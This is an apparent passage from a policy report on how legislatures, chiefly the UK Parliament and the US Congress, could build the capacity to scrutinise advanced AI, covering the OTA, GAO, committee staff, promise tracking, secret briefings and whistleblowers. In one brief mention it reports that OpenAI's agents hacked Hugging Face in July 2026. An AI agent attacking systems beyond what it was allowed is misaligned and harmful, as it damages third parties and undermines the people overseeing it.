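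This leaves little for Parliament to have caused. If Byrne's committee had never reported, Burnham would very probably have announced similar principles before Miami. The hearing may have affected the date. Burnham could expect the committee chairs to ask about AI, since several of them were already investigating it. The calls, the letter and the press release all fell within the three days up to the session. That looks like an anticipated reaction, though perhaps it moved the announcement by only a week or two. Burnham said it had felt right to begin the conversation in front of the committee, but he might simply have wanted a serious-looking setting for what he had already decided to say.

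The history of the institute's access to models so far counts against the explanation, suggested by Kingdon's theory of agenda-setting, that the long run of debates made the idea of controlling AI developers familiar to ministers. The science committee raised the problem of access in 2024, Mohamed in December 2025, Tarassenko in January 2026 and Byrne's committee in November. After the summer's incidents, ministers were paying attention and a proposal was ready, which are the conditions in which the theory expects a familiar idea to succeed. But the government adopted the idea of independent checks without the legal power that would guarantee them.

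This is unsurprising on the conditional view, because nobody could have forced the government to include it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may give MPs a way to do so, since it is still before Parliament and its subject is close enough for them to try amendments about AI developers. If ministers concede a legal right of access while the bill can still be amended, the threat of a vote will be a better explanation than the debates in Westminster Hall.

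The government's national plan for cyber defence should appear on 9 December, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. The government's reply to the human rights committee is already late, and its reply to Byrne's committee is due in January. New promises on transparency or auditing would be weak evidence of the committees' influence, because the laboratories and the White House also favour these measures. Protection for whistleblowers would be stronger evidence, because it is on the committee's list but not Burnham's, the companies have little reason to ask for it, and the committee's inquiry opened with people who had left the companies.

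## What legislatures would need to use these forums well on advanced AI

When Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026, he read to MPs from a letter in which the AI Security Institute gave its view of the risks. Nobody who works for Parliament tests AI models, so the MPs depended on the prime minister for information they needed to question him.

Legislative capacity is the staff, expertise, time, information and procedures that a legislature can bring to a subject. Reformers in Britain and the United States have proposed ways to add to all of these. Researchers have rarely measured whether such reforms change policy, so most of the evidence is about earlier steps, such as who testifies or how often agencies do what auditors recommend.

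### Expert advice

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to warn it early about the good and bad effects of new technologies. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes how it worked. A committee chair could ask for a study, and staff would consult outside experts and set out the options without recommending one. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office and could issue subpoenas, and government agencies had to give it the information it requested. The OTA produced about 750 reports and papers before Congress stopped its funding in 1995, when it cost about $21 million a year.

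Supporters credit the OTA with shaping laws on energy, health and the environment. The best test of its contribution came when it closed. Two House committees, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, had requested 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the small business committee had requested one. Ban and colleagues found that the two heavy users invited fewer researchers to testify once the reports stopped, which suggests that the reports had not simply replaced outside experts. Before the closure, 7.3% of witnesses came from universities and think tanks. In the two committees, that share then fell by at least 24% compared with the others. At ten witnesses a hearing, that is about one fewer researcher in every six hearings.

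Ban and colleagues suspect that the committees had lost the people who knew which scientists to invite. But Congress also cut committee staff in the same year, and Republicans had just won the House for the first time in four decades. The comparison accounts for changes that affected every committee equally, but it cannot rule out that the new chairs of these two committees cared less about academic witnesses. A drop in the number of professors testifying also does not prove that laws got worse.

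Erica Goldman argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that the OTA closed because too few members used it. The rules probably contributed, since ordinary members could not request studies and so lost little when it closed. The new majority also wanted a smaller government and began with Congress's own budget. Representative Ron Packard praised the OTA's "invaluable service" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. In 1984 the Pentagon had asked it to withdraw a paper on missile defence, one of President Reagan's favourite projects, and the OTA refused. An office that doubted an AI company's safety claims could expect similar treatment.

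The most common complaint about the OTA was that it was slow. Its reports usually took 18 months to two years. A similar office that began studying AI agents on the day of Iqbal Mohamed's Westminster Hall debate in December 2025 would still have been working on the study when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and when Burnham announced his principles that November. The OTA also gave briefings and testimony while its studies were under way, and an office advising on AI would have to make that its main job.

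Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the OTA simply by funding it. The House included $6 million for this in a 2019 spending bill, but the final act left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes a newer bill with a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, has drafted two more, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026).

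| Proposal | What members would get | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the OTA under the 1972 law | Long studies for committees | $6 million in recent requests | No funding since 1996 |
| Congressional Office of Technology | Answers to questions within two weeks | Not specified | House bill, October 2026 |
| Tech FUTURES Act | A legal basis for the audit office's technology team; memos and briefings, secret if necessary | $13.4 million a year for ten years | Draft seeking a sponsor, July 2026 |
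| Tech CONNECT Act | A science adviser who sends questions to the right office; monthly off-the-record briefings | Not specified | Draft seeking a sponsor, July 2026 |

The two-week deadline would deal with the complaint about speed, but only if the office already employed somebody who knew the answer. The office might borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year. They would know more about current AI than a permanent official, but they would leave just as they had learned how Congress works, and some would return to companies that committees were questioning. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* favours both a new OTA and a stronger technology team in the audit office. That would invite the complaint about duplication that helped close the original OTA.

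Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set up its technology team in 2019. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments that the GAO has finished or begun since then, including three on generative AI. None of the titles is about whether companies can control their most capable models. Congress does use the GAO. Its staff testified 46 times in the 2025 financial year, and members or witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings.

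Congress also changed the law after the GAO recommended that the Social Security Administration share its full list of deaths with the Treasury, to stop payments to dead people. Congress first allowed the sharing for three years, and in the first year the Treasury found, prevented or recovered $109 million in wrong payments. Congress then made the arrangement permanent. Regulating AI companies will meet more opposition than stopping payments to dead people.

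The GAO's funding has been flat since 2024, and its 2027 budget request would leave it with a tenth fewer staff than in 2024. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut, according to CSRL's *OTA*, a campaign page, but Congress did not enact it. A majority that dislikes its advisers can always dismiss them, and the best protection is probably for members of both parties to rely on them.

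Britain's closest equivalent to the OTA is the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which is more than 35 years old. Bennett's *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* describes its short briefings, introductions to experts and confidential answers to members' enquiries, and credits it with helping committees in particular. Nearly all the parliamentarians and staff in POST's two-year study, *Role of Research in UK Parliament* (2017), considered research useful, according to Adam Afriyie's *Windsor MP Welcomes Landmark Study Examining Use of Research by Parliamentarians*, a notice from the MP who chaired POST. However, few people would tell a researcher that research isn't useful. The University of Lincoln's *Engaging with Parliament* (2021), a guide for academics, warns that research sometimes arrives too late to affect a decision or is too technical to understand.

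MPs also have briefings from the House of Commons Library. The Library's *AI safety* (2026) came out on 12 October, the day before Liam Byrne's business committee began its hearings on AI security. It explains the main risks and the disagreements about them. It also notes that ministers had not yet used the powers they took earlier in the year to make rules on illegal AI-generated content, and an MP who read that could ask why. But an MP can't learn from the briefing whether a company's account of its own model is true. A revived OTA couldn't establish that either, unless the company let OTA staff examine the model.

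### Staff and witnesses

A quarter of the witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data came from federal agencies, about 9% from companies and about 8% from universities and think tanks. House committees invite more officials, researchers and companies when they have no bill yet and are still learning about a subject. Once they have a bill, they turn to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell them how people will react to it.

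A committee seems to get its best information when it has the least leverage, which complicates the conditional view. It could hold two rounds of hearings, first with researchers and former employees, and then with company chiefs, called to answer them once there is a bill to amend. Byrne's committee did something like this in four weeks, with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already before Parliament.

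Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president's opponents controlled the House, officials' share of the witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, while researchers' share rose by about two points and that of Congress's own advisers by about one. The American office that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department, so a House controlled by the president's opponents may hear less from the officials who know most about those models.

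Staff find the witnesses, draft the questions and check afterwards what happened. Ban, Park and You (2025), in *How Congress Gathers Information*, argue that committees with more resources of their own can call on more experts, and Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to "staff up". Much oversight is staff work that never reaches a hearing. Selin and Grace Moore describe how a House committee investigated a secret Facebook group where Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths. Staff read the posts and emails, drew on reports by the GAO and an inspector general, and published their findings after more than two years without a hearing on the group. "Everyone wants us to do a hearing," one staff member complained to Selin and Moore, adding that people had no idea how much work it took.

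Suppose an AI specialist costs a British committee £100,000 a year, including pension and office costs. Five would cost £500,000, a thousandth of the £500 million that the government's Budget provided for AI testing and cyber defence. The best objection is that the money may not buy better scrutiny. Staff can prepare questions meant to embarrass as easily as questions meant to inform. AI companies can also pay far more, so a good recruit may soon leave to work for one. Giving the money to individual members instead of committees would be riskier, because members of Congress from both parties have been moving their office resources from legislation to work in their districts.

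Experiments suggest that legislators respond to information they are given. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico's voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members voted more in line with their constituents than the other half did. The political scientist Adam Zelizer arranged briefings on particular bills for randomly chosen members of a state legislature, who became more likely to co-sponsor those bills. In Brazil, the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about research on tax reminder letters, and their towns became ten percentage points more likely to send such letters.

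The legislators in the American experiments could vote on the proposal or put their names to the bill, and a Brazilian mayor can have the letters sent, but an MP who learns something before a Westminster Hall debate still has to persuade a minister. No experiment seems to have tested whether a better-informed speech is more likely to persuade one.

Campaigners have done some of members' preparation for debates on advanced AI, at no cost to Parliament, as PauseAI did for Mohamed and ControlAI did for Lord Hunt. A backbencher may have one researcher, who also answers constituents' letters, while a campaign group can offer someone who has spent a year reading about little besides AI. Companies also lobby ministers and members, so if members refused campaigners' help, they would have less information, and a larger share of it would come from companies.

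The case against accepting a campaign group's help is that a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence will choose evidence in favour of stopping it. Its help can also make a debate a weaker signal. If one group briefed six MPs, a minister should count their warnings as roughly one, and she may then discount speakers whom nobody briefed. Members would do better to accept the help, say publicly that they had it, and ask the Commons Library to check the brief before they speak. The Library's check matters more than the declaration, because a minister can learn from a declaration whom to distrust but not which claims are true.

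### Deadlines, promises and debating time

A department that misses the two-month deadline for answering a committee report faces only a complaint. The Commons could require the minister to explain in the chamber any reply that is more than a month late. For the government's overdue answer to the human rights committee's AI report, the minister would have to appear in mid-December. Each late reply would take up perhaps an hour of parliamentary time. Nobody has tried this, so there is no direct evidence that it would work. The best objection is that a department can meet any deadline with an empty answer, and officials in a hurry are more likely to write one.

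Chi Onwurah used a method that needs fewer resources in her September letter about OpenAI's agents, which the House of Commons released. She gave Kanishka Narayan a deadline and told him she intended to publish his reply, so the public would also see if he did not answer.

Empty answers are easier to spot if someone keeps a public list of promises. The GAO follows up its own recommendations. It has made more than 4,000 on cyber security since 2010, and agencies had carried out about 84% of those by August 2025. Russell and Benton put the figure for British select committees at about 44%. Auditors' recommendations are narrower and less political, so tracking explains at most part of the gap.

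A parliamentary list for AI would need one clerk, who would record each of the ministers' promises, its date, what would count as keeping it and when to check. Narayan's promise to look further at health advice from chatbots would have no entry for what would count as keeping it, because he did not say what he would do. MPs could then ask him to specify this. Ministers may promise less if they know a clerk is keeping a record. Parliament could do without the vague promises, but the officials who draft ministers' speeches would probably remove the firm ones first.

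A regular slot for questions on AI is another inexpensive idea. In October 2026 the Labour peer Lord Nagaraju asked whether the Lords would pilot one. According to the reply on the UK Parliament website, the committee in charge of procedure had no plans to do so because peers could already use topical questions, urgent questions to ministers and written questions. The record partly supports this, since peers raised advanced AI or an AI law at least five times between November 2025 and June 2026. But a peer generally needs to win a ballot or get the Lord Speaker's permission to ask a topical or urgent question in the chamber, so no peer can plan to repeat one three months later.

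A fixed slot would provide the predictable scrutiny that the Institute for Government thought useful. However, ministers could still give nearly identical answers every quarter, as they did for eight months without a fixed slot. The House of Commons Liaison Committee proposed a stronger version in 2019, asking for a permanent right to choose the subject of debate on three days. It also wanted committee chairs to answer MPs' questions in Westminster Hall about their work. This might lead chairs to follow up their own reports more carefully.

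Ministers can also disrupt scrutiny by reorganising the government, because most Commons committees shadow a single department. In July 2026, the government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been in charge of AI policy. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes how peers used an urgent question to press ministers about funding and strategy. Narayan now sits in both the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. Onwurah's committee, which had followed AI for years, still had its old name in September and kept writing to Narayan. Byrne's committee shadowed the enlarged department and opened its own inquiry.

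The reorganisation does not seem to have reduced scrutiny, since Byrne's committee reported within weeks. The bigger risk is to follow-up, because each committee can now assume that the other is checking whether Narayan kept a promise, and he can tell either of them that he has already answered. Commons rules let members of one committee take part in some of another's proceedings, so the two could question him together.

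### Access to people and secrets

British committees can formally summon witnesses and documents much as committees of Congress can, but the Commons has no practical way to punish anyone who refuses. In 2019 the Liaison Committee set out three options: do nothing, reassert the Commons' old claim to punish people, or pass a law to make the power enforceable. The committee's members could not agree on the last two.

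Selin and Moore point out that the US executive usually hands over information without a dispute. It may do so because it knows a subpoena could follow, so the subpoena power could matter even if committees seldom use it. Using it can be slow. The committee that investigated the Border Patrol group had to fight the administration for witnesses and unredacted records. The best objection to a stronger power in Britain is that most leading AI companies keep their staff and files abroad, where a British summons has little effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta sent representatives to Byrne's committee anyway. A stronger power would be more useful against ministers and companies based in Britain.

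The AI Security Institute could help members more than a summons would, because its staff have tested models that nobody else outside the companies had seen. It could brief a few members in private. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, already sees secret material about the intelligence agencies and publishes reports with the sensitive parts removed. An MP who knew that testers had found a fault in a model could ask the company in public what it had fixed before release, without revealing the fault. The briefings would mainly require a secure room and some vetting.

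There are two serious objections. Members could not quote what they heard, so campaigners and colleagues could not use it to put pressure on a minister. The institute also tests models only with the companies' consent, so a company that expects MPs to hear the results may share less. Parliament could avoid the second problem by asking only for the institute's general conclusions, without company data. The institute's letter to Burnham was of this kind. If the institute had sent the Liaison Committee a copy a week before the hearing, the MPs could have prepared questions about it.

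In the United States, the House science committee approved a bill in June, also by Obernolte, that would give the institute's American counterpart, the Center on AI Standards and Innovation, a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress could use such a law to require the centre to brief members of both parties, whoever is president.

Former employees have given committees some of their most useful evidence on technology companies, from Christopher Wylie on Cambridge Analytica to the people who opened Byrne's inquiry. Current employees know more about a company's current models but have more to lose by speaking. Punishing a witness for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee has been an offence in Britain since 1892, but that does little to help an engineer whose employer is in California, or one who fears losing her shares.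 In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements that could have cost them their shares if they criticised the company. A law could cancel any such clause where the criticism is evidence to a legislature, and also forbid companies to dismiss employees for giving that evidence.

Protecting whistleblowers would cost the public almost nothing. There is stronger evidence that whistleblowers change what members ask for than that they change policy. Frances Haugen's testimony about Instagram helped produce a bill, which has not yet become law. An insider may exaggerate, or reveal a weakness that attackers could use. Committees can reduce both risks by hearing sensitive evidence in private first and giving the company, or the institute, a chance to answer it.

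### What each view would pay for

Sceptics would not spend much on better debates, but they might still pay for the clerk who keeps the list and for the Westminster Hall ballot experiment, because both would help to show whether the debates change anything. If they don't, Parliament could use the time for something else.

People who think debates work by informing ministers and spreading ideas would put expert advice first. They would want researchers to testify before the government settles its policy, and they would want a regular slot so that officials always have another question to prepare for. The OTA's late reports should worry them, since information has little effect once a decision is made.

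On the conditional view, the most useful thing a legislature could pay for is a lawyer who can turn a committee's recommendation into an amendment. The committees that won the smoking ban and the stricter rules for bankers both had a bill to work on, and Byrne's committee has one now. With a few days of a drafter's time, its members could table an amendment that gives the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models, and a minister would have to accept it, bargain over it or defeat it. The Commons authorities may rule that the amendment falls outside the scope of a cyber security bill, so the drafter should also look for the next bill that would fit.

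A legislature with little money should start with the list of promises, because one clerk can keep it and all three views give a reason to have one. It should also set the date of the follow-up session before the first session ends, which costs nothing. It can borrow much of its expert advice from the GAO and the Commons Library, which publish theirs online. A committee can then put Senator Stevenson's question to each regulator and ask which of its existing powers cover AI. The next expense should be a specialist on the committee's staff. A new technology office should come last, because the OTA took most of a decade to win the trust of both parties and then lost its budget within a year of an election.
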